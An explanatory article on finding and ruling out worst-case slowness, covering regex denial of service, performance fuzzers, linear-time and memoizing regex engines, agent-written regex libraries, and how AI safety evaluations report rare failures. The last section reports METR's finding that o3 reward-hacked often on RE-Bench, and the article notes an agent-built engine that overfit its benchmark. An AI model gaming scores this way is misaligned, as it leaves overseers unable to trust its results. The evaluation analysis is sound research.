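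Thousands of modules contained a slow regex, but Davis concludes that backtracking engines are usually fast enough in practice, so these cases do not show that every slow regex needs urgent repair. The damage depends on how long the text can get, how often the program runs the regex on it, and whether anything stops a match that takes too long. David Galbraith replaced Atom's slow regex with one that was still quadratic. Davis found that the new regex would take more than five milliseconds only on lines longer than about 2,000 characters, which is acceptable in a text editor. On Stack Overflow's home page, however, a quadratic regex brought down the site.

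## Searching for the slowest input with fuzzers

A tester who writes a slow input by hand, such as a sorted list or a descending row of heights, must first work out what slows the program down. A fuzzer automates the search by generating inputs, running the program on each one and recording what happens, often thousands of times a second. Most fuzzers look for crashes, but some research tools look for slow inputs.

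### How a fuzzer finds its way

Purely random inputs rarely get far into a program. A 2024 article on the security site secret.club gives the example of a bug that appears only if the input begins with the letters abcd. Four bytes have 2^32 possible values, so random inputs trigger the bug about once in 4.3 billion tries.

A coverage-guided fuzzer works in stages. It randomly changes (mutates) an input it already has, records which parts of the code the new input reaches, and keeps that input if it reaches new code. If the program checks the letters one at a time, an input that begins with "a" reaches the second check, so the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it further. If every mutation changes the right byte, each letter takes about 256 guesses, and all four take roughly 1,000.

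Coverage is a poor guide to slowness, because a slow input often runs the same code as a fast one, only more times. The widely used fuzzers AFL and libFuzzer count repetitions but sort the counts into eight ranges, and the highest range begins at 128. They are therefore unlikely to keep an input that runs a loop 250 times if they already have one that runs it 130 times.

### SlowFuzz: keeping the inputs that cost more

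*SlowFuzz* (Petsios, Keromytis and colleagues, 2017) selects inputs by the estimated number of instructions the program executes, instead of by code coverage. It keeps the inputs with the highest counts and mutates them further. The paper's example is a quicksort that uses the first element as the pivot. On the list 8, 5, 3, 7, 9, the quicksort executes 37 lines of code. Changing the 8 to a 1 raises this to 52, so SlowFuzz keeps the new list. Further changes that raise the count lead to a fully sorted list, which is the worst case, although SlowFuzz has no information about sorting.

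The textbook regex `^(a+)+$` shows how much this guidance can help. Suppose an idealized fuzzer starts with 41 lower-case letters and changes one letter at random each time. The regex engine makes 2^k − 1 attempts before rejecting a text that begins with k a's and then a different letter. Each a added to that opening run roughly doubles the number of attempts, so the fuzzer keeps the change. A mutation has a 1 in 1,066 (41 × 26) chance of putting an a in the right position. After about 29,000 mutations, the text begins with 27 a's, which took about five seconds to reject in Microsoft's measurement. Drawing texts at random would produce such a text about once in 10^38 tries.

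Petsios and colleagues count instructions because other activity on the machine disturbs timings. On the quicksort from the OpenBSD operating system, their search found inputs that needed 3.3 times as many instructions as the fastest input it had tried. When they guided the search by measured time or coverage instead, the slowest inputs needed only about 23 per cent more.

| Program | Input size | Slowest input found |
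|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 64 bytes | 41.6 times the fastest; 85% of the worst case |
| Simple quicksort | 64 bytes | 5.1 times the fastest; 84% of the worst case |
| Four widely used quicksorts | 64 bytes | 1.09 to 3.3 times the fastest |
| File decompression with bzip2 | 250 bytes | about 300 times slower than early inputs |
| PHP hash table | 64 keys | 20 collisions; 31% of the worst case |

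For the first hour, every file that SlowFuzz produced took bzip2 about 0.0006 seconds to decompress. Within the next six minutes, a mutation switched on an obsolete feature of the file format, and the time jumped to 0.1 seconds. It later reached about 0.2 seconds. A tester who stopped after an hour would have missed this slowdown. SlowFuzz took about 40 hours to reach its hash table result, starting from an input that already caused eight collisions.

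Petsios and colleagues also ran two experiments on PCRE, a backtracking regex library. In the first, SlowFuzz generated patterns of up to ten characters and matched them against random text. Over 100 sessions, it produced 6,201 valid patterns that increased the work of matching. A separate analysis program classed 78 of them as exponential and 765 as superlinear, which in the paper means worse than quadratic. This kind of search is useful for a service that lets strangers supply patterns.

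The second experiment is closer to ReDoS, where the attacker controls only the text. SlowFuzz searched for slow texts for 25 fixed patterns from web firewalls and found slowdowns of 8 to 25 per cent. These patterns may have no slower texts, or the search may have missed them. SlowFuzz used the same eight count ranges as ordinary fuzzers, so once a step had run 128 times, it could not detect when a new text made that step run more often. Petsios and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their prototype and suggest more precise counters.

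### PerfFuzz: keeping inputs that look worse at first

A search that keeps only slower inputs can also get stuck, because it may have to go through faster inputs to reach a very slow one. *PerfFuzz* (Lemieux, Padhye and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a program that counts how often each word occurs in a text. The program stores the words in a hash table, so it slows down when many words share a slot.

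The PerfFuzz example starts with the text "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", whose eight different words all have separate slots. If a mutation replaces the space between "brown" and "fox" with an underscore, the new word collides with "dog" by landing in the same slot. The text now has one word fewer, so the program does less work overall, and a search for inputs that increase total work would discard it. But the program now has to step past one word in a slot to reach another, which no earlier input made it do. PerfFuzz keeps an input if it makes the program run any single step more often than any earlier input did. It can therefore keep this text and build up more collisions, until the total work far exceeds that of the original.

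Lemieux and colleagues compared PerfFuzz with SlowFuzz on four common C libraries that read images, compressed data and XML. They ran each tool 20 times per library, for six hours per run, and limited inputs to 500 bytes. PerfFuzz's slowest inputs took 1.9 to 24.7 times as many steps as SlowFuzz's, even though SlowFuzz tried more inputs.

They also searched for slow texts for a regex that checks web addresses, with length limits from 10 to 60 bytes. The work needed to match the texts grew quadratically with length for PerfFuzz's texts, but only slightly faster than linearly for SlowFuzz's. A tester who had used only SlowFuzz would have concluded that the regex was almost harmless.

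PerfFuzz started from a row of zero bytes, with no information about web addresses, and still generated inputs containing "ftp". Lemieux and colleagues suspect that SlowFuzz had trouble because a partly correct address gets the matcher further without necessarily increasing the total amount of computation.

### When most mutations produce nonsense

Random mutations mostly produce malformed input, which many programs reject almost at once. Le, Pasareanu and colleagues identify this in *SAFFRON* as a weakness of common fuzzers when inputs must follow a grammar. A fuzzer may run millions of inputs and test little beyond the code that rejects malformed ones.

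The secret.club article discusses the fuzzing of the Rust regex crate, the linear-time engine that Luu compared with FRE. The crate had been in OSS-Fuzz, which continuously fuzzes open-source software, for several years. The first byte of each input determined where the pattern ended and the text began, so no pattern could be longer than 255 bytes. A mutation that changed this byte or the length of the input could change the meaning of all the other bytes.

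A replacement that turns random bytes into well-formed patterns took 30 minutes to write. In less than a minute, it found a pattern that took so long to compile that the test timed out. The pattern repeated an empty item many times. The crate limited the memory a compiled pattern could use, on the assumption that this also limited compile time, but the empty items used almost no memory.

The Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for the regex crate (CVE-2022-24713)* (2022) rates the severity "high" for services that accept patterns from untrusted users. It reports no known danger to services that use their own patterns on outside text. The new fuzzer has also missed crashes and wrong results that users have since reported. It may hardly test the matching itself, because the texts it generates may have little to do with its patterns.

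### WEDGE: a model describes what slow looks like

Language models can supply some of the knowledge that a fuzzer lacks. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency*, combine a language model with a fuzzer in WEDGE. They assume that a model can recognize what makes one part of a program slow more easily than it can find an input that causes the slowness.

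WEDGE first runs a program on its existing tests and picks two similar inputs, one much slower than the other. A model gets the code and the number of times each line ran on each input. It writes conditions that should hold when the program is slow, such as "this list is in descending order", and inserts them into the program as checks. A coverage-guided fuzzer then searches for new inputs. Meeting a condition counts as reaching new code, so the fuzzer keeps inputs that meet one. The model also writes a custom mutator, which changes inputs to make the conditions more likely to hold while keeping the required format.

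One of their examples is a contest problem about whether a·x + b·y = c has a solution in non-negative whole numbers. The program tries values of x and y up to 10,000 each, so it can check nearly 100 million pairs. But it stops at the first solution, so its running time depends on how a, b and c are related as well as on their size.

To compare WEDGE with two other methods, Yang and colleagues chose 300 problems from the CodeContests collection whose solutions varied widely in how much computation they needed. WEDGE produced tests for 207 of them. The team dropped the problems for which another method produced no valid inputs, which left 154 problems with 33,020 C++ programs. One of the other methods, EvalPerf, has a model write an input generator and increases the input size until the program hits a time or memory limit. EvalPerf needs a reference solution, so the team tried it with the slowest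 solution and with a random one. The other method prompts a model to write a generator of slow tests. Slowdowns are relative to the tests included in CodeContests.

| Source of tests | Average instructions | Programs it slowed most | Mean slowdown | Median slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEDGE | 596 million | 59% | 363 | 1.65 |
| Direct request to a model | 387 million | 15% | 275 | 1.52 |
| EvalPerf, slowest reference | 323 million | 12% | 146 | 1.63 |
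| EvalPerf, random reference | 321 million | 14% | 166 | 1.54 |

The mean slowdown of 363 times comes from a minority of programs that became enormously slower. The median slowdown was only 1.65 times, barely more than EvalPerf's. WEDGE's advantage is clearer in the share of programs it slowed more than the other tools did. Its lead was also larger on problems with inputs under a kilobyte, where length alone can't slow a program much.

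AFL++, a standard coverage-guided fuzzer, did poorly without the model's help. After an hour per program, the median slowdown of its tests was 0.99, so they were no slower than the tests already in the collection. Removing the custom mutator had the largest effect, lowering WEDGE's average from 596 million instructions to 154 million. Removing the inserted checks lowered it to 402 million.

Slow tests can also help a model optimise code. In another experiment, GPT-4o rewrote 280 slow Python programs to make them faster. It cut the instruction count by 31 per cent with no measurements, 40 per cent with measurements from the collection's own tests, and 49 per cent with measurements from WEDGE's tests.

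### ShadowProbe: a model writes the generator

WEDGE needs a complete program and a set of tests to start from. *ShadowProbe* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for slow functions inside large libraries, where neither may be available. It focuses particularly on operations that look trivial but can be slow. In Python, for instance, removing the first character of a text copies all the others. Removing n characters one at a time therefore takes quadratic time, although the code contains only one loop.

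ShadowProbe scans a library for loops, recursion and calls with hidden running time of this kind. For each suspicious function, it gathers the definitions the function needs to run. A language model then writes several generators, small programs that take a number n and produce an input of about that size. ShadowProbe keeps the generator whose inputs make the running time grow fastest. It then runs the function on inputs of increasing size, three times per size, and uses the times to classify the growth as polynomial, exponential, or no worse than n log n. Because one small generator can produce slow inputs of any size, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2018) had already searched for such generators without a language model.

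In five projects, including the standard Python interpreter and the Java development kit, Xie and colleagues found 162 cases that they judged real after checking them by hand. Maintainers have confirmed 84 and fixed 41. The number of separate flaws is smaller, because several functions in Python's email module call the same quadratic parser and each counts as a case. One finding was an exponential slowdown that had been in Python's standard library since 2013. It appears when each class in a long chain inherits from the two before it, because the code keeps recomputing the same results.

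To measure accuracy, the team went through 281 suspicious functions in the email module by hand and judged 69 of them to be slow in the worst case. The table converts their published percentages into counts.

| Method | Slow functions found (of 69) | False alarms (of 212) |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowProbe | 49 | 27 |
| With only one generator per function | 37 | 25 |
| Without running the code | 5 | 7 |
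| HypoFuzz, guided by running time | 5 | 0 |

About a third of ShadowProbe's 76 alarms were wrong, so a person still has to check each one. In the third row, a model judged whether code could be slow without measurements. It had the code and a generator for slow inputs, but it missed 64 of the 69 slow functions. The model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is cheap, and a stronger one might do better.

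HypoFuzz, a fuzzer for Python, found as few. Xie and colleagues had adapted it by hand to search for long running times, and they think it would need much more work specific to the email module. Their result shows how little a fuzzer guided by running time may find without a description of plausible inputs, but it doesn't show that such fuzzers are generally this weak.

### Whether agents fuzz without being told

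In September 2026 Dan Luu reported how coding agents test their own work. He had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol implement the Zstd compression format in Rust. He tried 26 variants of the prompt, most of which named a testing technique or tool, and ran each 160 times, half at medium effort and half at a higher setting. Hidden tests checked whether the results were correct but did not measure speed, so the study is only indirectly relevant to slow inputs.

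The agents wrote ordinary tests with fixed inputs by default. When Luu told them to choose whatever technique was best, most still did this, and only a few did a little fuzzing.

Most agents told to fuzz sent the program random bytes, which it rejected as invalid, or valid files with random changes, which it usually rejected too. Agents generated random inputs with the right structure in only 10 of the 160 runs. Half of those runs found real bugs, some of them hard to spot. Overall, the agents told to fuzz did slightly worse than those given no testing instructions, though Luu warns against reading much into the exact ranking.

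Luu also wrote a short set of testing instructions in about two minutes. They told agents, among other things, to avoid random inputs that all end in the same error and to aim for ones that reach interesting states. This variant scored highest, and more of its agents wrote somewhat meaningful random tests, though the tests were still worse than Luu would expect from a person.

These habits would probably be no better for finding slow inputs. If a program rejects random bytes immediately, the test doesn't measure its speed on valid data. In the same write-up, Luu mentions an agent that searched a 44-kilobyte file with a regex in Perl. He stopped the search after two hours and 20 minutes, before it had finished. The Rust crate finished the same search in 0.6 seconds.

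### The case for fuzzing by default

Luu nevertheless thinks that random testing should be the normal way to test software. His *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026) reports that fuzzers written by models find real and often serious bugs in most projects within minutes, but miss basic things that a person would cover even in a hurry. Even when he tells a model which input features to vary, it fails to combine them sensibly. He suggests that such poor fuzzers succeed either because most projects have weak tests or because fuzzing is unusually effective.

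His main argument is that a project that runs the same tests on every change may repeat one test a thousand times a day, when it could run a thousand different tests in the same time. He bases this on his years at the chip designer Centaur, where about 1,000 machines served some 20 designers and 20 test engineers. About 80 per cent of the machines generated and ran new tests, and the rest repeated tests that had once found a bug. By his account, the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

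He finds the argument stronger now that agents can make hundreds of changes a day, because anything the tests don't protect will quickly get worse. Speed on rare inputs is easy to lose this way. For example, Cloudflare's engineers removed a safeguard while making their firewall faster.

Centaur differed from most software companies in other ways too, and Luu thinks its career test engineers probably mattered more than the random tests. His comparisons come from experience, and he reports no controlled trial. He also finds that the tests need regular feedback, from people or from failures in use, to show what the fuzzer is missing. Detecting failures, a common difficulty in fuzzing, is easier when the target is speed, because a clock or a counter is enough to identify a slow run without any way to determine the right answer.

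### What the slowest input found can establish

If S is the set of inputs of size n that a fuzzer has tried, then

the largest T(x) among inputs x in S ≤ W(n),

where T(x) is the running time on input x and W(n) is the worst-case time. The slowest input found is therefore a lower bound on the worst case. One slow input proves that a program can be slow, but no number of fast ones proves that it cannot. More searching can only raise the bound or leave it where it is.

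The value of a search that finds nothing depends on how long it ran, how it chose which inputs to keep, and which inputs it could produce. SlowFuzz took more than an hour to find the first slow file for bzip2, and it missed the quadratic growth that PerfFuzz found in the web-address regex. The Rust crate's old fuzzer, since replaced, could not have found a problem that requires a 300-byte pattern, however long it ran.

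Fuzzers often limit input size because they work best with small inputs. AFL++ does not mutate inputs above one megabyte by default. Lemieux and colleagues' limit of 500 bytes would have excluded the line of 20,000 whitespace characters that took Stack Overflow offline. Counting steps at several input sizes partly makes up for this. When the input grows from 10 to 60 bytes, the number of steps grows by a factor of 6 if the growth is linear and 36 if it is quadratic, so the counts differ measurably even when both runs finish too quickly for anyone to notice a delay.

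Testing only very small inputs can still give the wrong growth rate. Xie and colleagues compared ShadowProbe with SPF-WCA, an older tool that analyses the possible paths through a program. One test program solved the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and took exponential time. SPF-WCA could not finish size 8 within 72 hours, so it used only sizes 1 to 7 and classed the growth as polynomial. ShadowProbe ran the program on inputs up to size 22 and classed the growth correctly.

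## Ruling out the worst case by design or by limits

Fuzzing gives only a lower bound on the worst-case time W(n). Ruling out slow inputs requires an upper bound, which must come from how the program works or from a limit that stops it when it takes too long. Developers of regex engines have tried both, and the resulting engines support fewer features, use more memory or run more slowly on ordinary text.

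### Engines that are linear by design

RE2, Go's standard regex package and the Rust regex crate track all the automaton's possible states at the same time. The Rust crate's documentation on docs.rs gives the worst case for a single search as O(m · n), meaning the number of steps is at most proportional to the pattern's size m times the text's length n.

The pattern can be larger than it looks, because m counts repetitions in full. `a{5}` means five a's, and `a{5}{5}{5}{5}{5}{5}`, which is only 19 characters long, means 5^6 = 15,625 of them. For a text of a million characters, m · n is 15.6 billion, which takes more than two and a half minutes at 100 million steps a second. The crate rejects patterns that become too big when expanded, but its default limit still allows some slow ones.

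This kind of slowness is easier to find than a text that makes a backtracking engine slow. According to the documentation, a pattern big enough to be slow in the Rust crate will probably be slow on any text, so a few timings on ordinary text should reveal the problem.

The main drawback is fewer features. According to Rust's documentation, the crate leaves out backreferences and look-around because nobody knows how to implement them efficiently. (Look-around checks what comes before or after a position without making it part of the match.) A contributor who proposed a time limit for regexes in the programming language Ruby advised against moving to RE2 instead, because "way too much would break". Cloudflare did move its firewall to RE2 after its 2019 outage.

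A linear-time engine may also be slower on ordinary text. Google noted in *RE2/J* (2015) that its Java version of RE2 was not always faster than Java's own engine.

### Remembering failed attempts

A backtracking engine is slow on `^(a+)+$` because it repeats work it has already done. On the text `aaaX`, it first matches the three a's as one run and fails at the X. It then matches `aa` and `a` as two runs, which brings it to the same position in the text with the same part of the pattern left to match. The engine tries to match the rest again, although this attempt must fail as the first one did.

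Davis, Servant and Lee (2021), in *Using Selective Memoization to Defeat Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS)*, proposed using memoization to record each failure as a pair consisting of an automaton state and a position in the text. If the engine reaches a recorded pair again, it abandons that route. For `^(a+)+$` and a text of 40 a's and an X, seven states and 42 positions allow at most 294 pairs, compared with the trillion attempts of an ordinary backtracking engine. For an automaton with Q states and a text of length n, the number of steps is at most proportional to Q² · n, so it grows at most linearly with the length of the text.

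The record uses one bit of memory per pair in the simplest version. Three quarters of the regexes that Davis and colleagues studied had 33 states or fewer. With 33 states and a text of 20,000 characters, the record takes about 80 kilobytes. They cite Russ Cox's suggestion of 32 kilobytes as a reasonable amount, and note that even this may be too much for a server with many clients.

They therefore recorded failures only at states with more than one incoming arrow, because two routes can come together only there. They also compressed the record by storing a run of identical entries as one. Their prototype could run 48,505 regexes known to be slow, and for all of them the number of steps grew linearly with the length of the text. Recording fewer states cut the memory for the median regex to about a tenth. With compression as well, 90 per cent of the regexes needed the same amount of memory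 however long the text was.

Backreferences weaken the guarantee, because the outcome also depends on what the earlier parts of the pattern matched. The engine has to include this in its records. If the pattern refers back to k earlier groups, the bound is proportional to

Q² · n^(2 + 2k),

or n⁴ for a single group. This is far better than exponential time, but a long text could still take far too long. In practice the growth is often slower, because 78 per cent of the regexes with backreferences refer only to groups of fixed width, such as an opening quotation mark.

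Ruby adopted memoization in version 3.2. Matching `^a*b?a*$` against 50,000 a's followed by an x took 10 seconds before the change and 0.003 seconds after it, according to the preview announcement (Ruby project, 2022). In the developers' experiments, about 90 per cent of regex matching became linear.

The optimisation proposed in Ruby's *Feature #19104* did not apply to patterns with look-around, backreferences or calls to other parts of the pattern. *Efficient Matching with Memoization for Regexes with Look-around and Atomic Grouping* (2024) extended the method to look-around and atomic groups. (Once an atomic group has matched, the engine does not go back to try other ways of matching it.) According to Ruby's later documentation, the optimisation now excludes look-around and atomic groups only when they are nested. It still excludes backreferences, calls and nested counted repetitions.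 A programmer can check a pattern with `Regexp.linear_time?`, but the documentation warns that an untrusted pattern may be unsafe even if it passes, because memoization can use a lot of memory.

Some regex engines record too few failed match attempts to guarantee linear time. Since 1999, Perl has recorded failures for at most 16 repetitions in a pattern, and only where the repeated part can vary in length. Davis and colleagues found that this protects `(a*)*` but not `(a|a)*`, which still takes exponential time, or `a*a*`, which takes quadratic time. A tester who tried only `(a*)*` would wrongly conclude that Perl had solved the problem.

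Java has a similar gap. *Selective Memoization for Efficient Backtracking Regular Expression Matching* (Berglund, van der Merwe and le Roux, 2026) examines Java's source code and finds that since version 9 it has recorded failures only for some of the outermost loops in a pattern. As a result, `((a+)+)+` still causes catastrophic backtracking. The paper proposes recording the smallest set of states that includes at least one from every loop, which is enough for linear-time matching. For the two kinds of automaton studied, an engine can find such a set in time proportional to the length of the pattern.

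### Stopping a match that takes too long

A limit works with any engine, and the programmer doesn't need to know why a match is slow. Microsoft's .NET lets programmers set a time limit, PHP and Perl count steps, and Ruby added a time limit in version 3.2. When a match reaches the limit, the program gets an error instead of an answer. Davis and colleagues describe choosing the limit as a "Goldilocks" problem, because a tight limit rejects valid input and a loose one allows moderate attacks.

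The Stack Overflow outage shows how hard it can be to choose a time limit. The Ruby proposal suggested that a one-second limit would suit almost all web applications. By Davis's estimate, the match that took Stack Overflow offline lasted about 200 milliseconds, so a one-second limit would not have stopped it. A 100-millisecond limit would have stopped it, but the site would then have failed to process a legitimate post. It would also have spent 100 milliseconds on every view of the home page, enough to keep ten processor cores busy at 100 views a second.

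Limiting input length does little against exponential regexes, because a few dozen characters may be enough to make them slow. Bhuiyan and colleagues, who reviewed ReDoS research and regex engines in 2024, tested a library that accepted only email addresses of 6 to 60 characters. A 25-character input made their test server unavailable.

### What the engines of nine languages do

Bhuiyan and colleagues found that the developers of four major regex engines (JavaScript, Ruby, C# and Java) had added defences. These use state tracking, memoization and derivatives. With derivatives, the engine works out after each character what pattern the rest of the text must match. The table gives the team's overall ratings.

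| Language | Defence | On by default | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust, Go | State tracking | Yes | Safe |
| JavaScript (V8) | Additional state-tracking engine | No | Partial |
| C# (.NET) | Time limit; additional engine based on derivatives | No | Partial |
| Ruby | Memoization; time limit | Memoization only | Partial |
| Java (OpenJDK) | Memoization of some loops | Yes | Partial |
| Perl | Memoization of some loops; step limit | Yes | Partial |
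| PHP | Step limit | Yes | Partial |
| Python | None | – | Not safe |

Some defences take more work to add than others. Ruby's required about 1,100 lines of code, or 5 per cent of the existing engine, while the new .NET engine required 5,417 lines, or 35 per cent.

To test the defences, the team took 500 regexes that a detector had predicted to be exponential and 500 predicted to be polynomial. They ran these with slow texts on each engine, using the version from before the change and the latest version with optional defences turned on. Far fewer regexes were slow in the new versions. Exponential cases disappeared in C# and JavaScript but remained in Ruby and Java, and polynomial cases remained in JavaScript and Java. JavaScript's new engine does not support features such as backreferences, so patterns that use them still run on the old one. Node.js programmers get no protection from the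 new engine unless they switch it on.

Java and Python seem to have changed little since. In *JEP draft*, Buchholz (2021) proposed making Java's regex performance predictable, but the proposal was still a draft in May 2025. In June 2026, Berglund and colleagues still described Java's memoization as incomplete and listed Python's standard library among the engines that don't use memoization.

### Weak evidence about attacks

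Whether the remaining slow cases matter depends on who can trigger them. Bhuiyan and colleagues found that most research doesn't address this. Only 10 of the 35 papers they reviewed explicitly say what an attacker can do, and 32 assume the attacker can send long requests as often as they like. But the web servers nginx and Apache Tomcat limit request headers to about 8,000 characters. The 2018 study of npm and PyPI used texts of 100,000 to a million characters to cause ten-second delays.

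Only seven papers tested an attack or defence on a complete system, and only one measured what happened to other users. The papers also use different thresholds for what counts as slow, ranging from one second to 100 seconds or from 10^4 to 10^10 steps. Bhuiyan and colleagues knew of no public account of an attacker using ReDoS to take down a real service.

They suggest calling a slow regex a vulnerability only if an attacker with little bandwidth can use it to disrupt a realistically deployed service for other users. They tested ten libraries against this definition on small cloud servers, sending 100 malicious requests a second for ten seconds. The official severity scores were a poor guide to the measured effects. A flaw in the library semver, rated 5.3 out of 10, cut the server's throughput to less than a tenth of its normal level when the malicious texts were 5,000 characters long, while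 a flaw in charset, rated 7.5, had almost no effect on typical response times.

In these tests, with texts of 5,000 characters, switching to the RE2 engine cut the share of requests that timed out from 75 per cent to zero for the code scanner semgrep and from 72 to 14 per cent for the code formatter black.

These criticisms concern attacks. They matter less for reliability, since nobody attacked Stack Overflow or Cloudflare.

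### Linear time for one match, quadratic time for all

The guarantee of linear time covers only a single match. Programs often need every match in a text, such as when replacing a word throughout a document. The usual method is to find one match, continue from where it ends, and repeat. Each search can take linear time, and there can be as many searches as characters, so the total time can grow with the square of the text's length.

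iev.ee's *finding all regex matches has always been O(n²)*, by the developer of a regex engine called RE#, illustrates this with the pattern `.*a|b` and a text of n b's. The pattern matches either any stretch of text that ends in an a, or a single b. The engine prefers the longer alternative, so it reads to the end of the text in search of an a. It finds none and reports the first b as a match. It then starts again at the second b and reads to the end once more. As in Tim Peters's search through a run of digits, the total is n(n + 1)/2 characters, here to report n matches. If a search of this kind takes a second, a text 100 times as long takes nearly three hours.

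Most descriptions of linear-time regex engines omit that finding all matches can take time quadratic in the length of the text. The Rust regex crate's documentation on docs.rs gives the worst case as O(m · n²) and adds, "There is no way to avoid this." It does offer a workaround, which is to report each match as soon as one is possible. This restores the linear bound but changes the results. For example, with the pattern `a+` and the text `aaaa`, the engine reports four one-letter matches instead of one four-letter match.

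Other engines show that the documentation's statement is too strong. The library nim-regex finds all matches in a single pass by storing possible matches until it can tell which ones count. This takes linear time but can use 16 times as much memory as the text itself. RE# has a "hardened" mode that first reads the text backwards to mark where matches can begin, then reads it forwards and follows all the candidates together. It always returns the longest match from a given starting point. The results can therefore differ from the Rust crate's, which prefers whichever alternative comes first in the pattern. These are the times for `.*a|b` on a row of b's:

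| Letters b | Normal mode | Hardened mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 ms | 0.028 ms |
| 10,000 | 73 ms | 0.3 ms |
| 50,000 | 1,800 ms | 1.6 ms |

Hardened mode was 3.0 to 8.7 times slower on ordinary text for five common patterns. The developer left it off by default, partly because the slow case needs both an unusual pattern and a suitable text. It cannot occur with a pattern such as `[A-Z][a-z]+`, which matches a capital letter followed by lowercase letters. The developer also wanted RE# to be the fastest engine on common workloads, and noted that if the default were 20 per cent slower on common benchmarks, "that's what people see". So a benchmark average can discourage protection against slow inputs even when a person, rather than an AI agent, makes the decision.

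### SafeRE: a linear-time engine written by agents

The regex engine FRE came from an agent that spent a month trying to raise a benchmark score. *SafeRE* (Aftandilian, 2026) describes a project with a different goal, which was to write a linear-time regex library. Aftandilian had once worked on Google's Java team, which considered writing such a library but estimated the work at two engineer-years and never began. In 2026, he had agents write all the code in his spare time, while he divided up the work, reviewed code and corrected the agents when they went wrong.

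SafeRE began as a Java version of RE2, whose design was already known to run in linear time. The goal then became to replace Java's own regex library without changing the results, except for features that rule out linear time, and this turned out to be the hard part. In RE2, for example, `[[:lower:]]` means any lower-case letter. Java accepts the same syntax but gives it a different meaning, and SafeRE had inherited RE2's meaning. A program that switched to SafeRE could therefore have received wrong results without any error message. Aftandilian writes that problems like this came up repeatedly.

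He relied mainly on tests to find them, in four stages:

1. He ran the existing test suites of RE2 and RE2/J until SafeRE passed them all.
2. He put SafeRE in place of Java's library in six large open-source projects and ran their tests.
3. He built a fuzzer.
4. He generated every regex of certain forms and compared SafeRE's results with those of Java's library. These comparisons cover about 20 billion cases and take days to run.

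Each of the later stages found bugs that the earlier ones had missed. Aftandilian still does not know whether SafeRE is ready for production, and thinks he can find out only if somebody deploys it. His post mentions performance tuning but gives no timings, and the 20 billion comparisons check SafeRE's answers, not its speed. The argument that SafeRE runs in linear time is therefore based on its design. A coding error could still make the running time worse than linear, for example by copying the text at every step.

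FRE shows that an agent trying to raise an average score can produce an engine that stalls on tests outside its suite, even when its instructions warn against overfitting. SafeRE shows that agents can write a regex library that passes very demanding correctness tests when an engineer directs them and requires linear time from the start. One project of each kind is too few to tell how much the linear-time requirement itself contributed. Aftandilian supervised his agents closely and gave them RE2 to build on, while Luu left his agent alone. Luu also published slow results from a holdout, and there are no comparable measurements for SafeRE.

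## How safety evaluations report rare, extreme failures

Safety evaluators rely on samples because nobody can put an upper bound on a large language model's behaviour in the way an engineer can bound a regex engine's running time, by working out how long each step can take. They run the model on a set of tasks and divide the number of runs in which it did something it should not have by the total number of runs. This failure rate is an average in which a failed run counts as 1 and any other run as 0, so it can hide a task on which the model always fails, just as a mean speedup can hide a slow test.

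### One rate for many tasks

Gabor and colleagues cited a reward-hacking rate of 0.7 per cent for OpenAI's o3 on one set of tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a post from June 2025, shows that the rate can be much higher on other tasks. The 0.7 per cent figure is for an early version of o3 on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, the same model reward-hacked far more often, and on one task it did so in every run. This was perhaps because the model could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, though the tasks may also have been harder.

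A pooled failure rate combines the rates on separate tasks:

pooled rate = sum of wₜ · pₜ over all tasks t,

where pₜ is the failure rate on task t and wₜ is the share of runs spent on that task. The formula has the same form as the one for average-case running time, and again whoever assembles the suite chooses the weights. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks with ten runs each. A model that always fails on one task and never on the others has a pooled rate of 1 per cent. So does a model that fails in one run out of 100 on every task. Adding 100 easy tasks would halve the first model's rate, but a user whose work resembles the bad task would still see it fail every time.

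A failure rate also doesn't measure how bad each failure is. A misplaced comma and a deleted database each count as one failure. The geometric mean of a set of speedups, by contrast, falls at least slightly when a slow test gets slower.

The count also depends on how well evaluators can spot failures. On HCAST, METR had a second model read the transcripts, and people then checked the runs it flagged. On RE-Bench, staff looked for suspiciously high scores and read every run in the three task families where cheating had produced those scores. METR compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The second model caught four cases and the search for high scores caught three, for a total of five different cases. METR concludes that it may be missing a significant share of reward hacking. It also removes successful reward hacks from its published capability scores, so those scores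 alone do not show how often a model cheated.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose a model fails in none of n test runs. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95 per cent bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

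| Runs without a failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model that completes 300 runs without a failure may never fail, but the result is also compatible with 10,000 failures in a million uses. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

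The bound assumes that the test runs are a random sample of how people will use the model. It does not apply if an attacker chooses the inputs. Repeated runs can also make n look larger than it is. Suppose the 300 runs are ten repeats of each of 30 tasks, and the model either always or never fails on a given task. The repeats then add no information, so n is 30, and the model could still fail every time on up to 9.5 per cent of such tasks.

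Some industries need far lower failure rates than testing can demonstrate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing through testing alone that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years.

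### Succeeding every time

Some evaluators run each task several times and measure how often the agent succeeds every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced this measure as pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. In the benchmark, an agent serves a customer, played by another language model, while following a company's rules. The benchmark then compares the company's final database with the correct one. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25 per cent.

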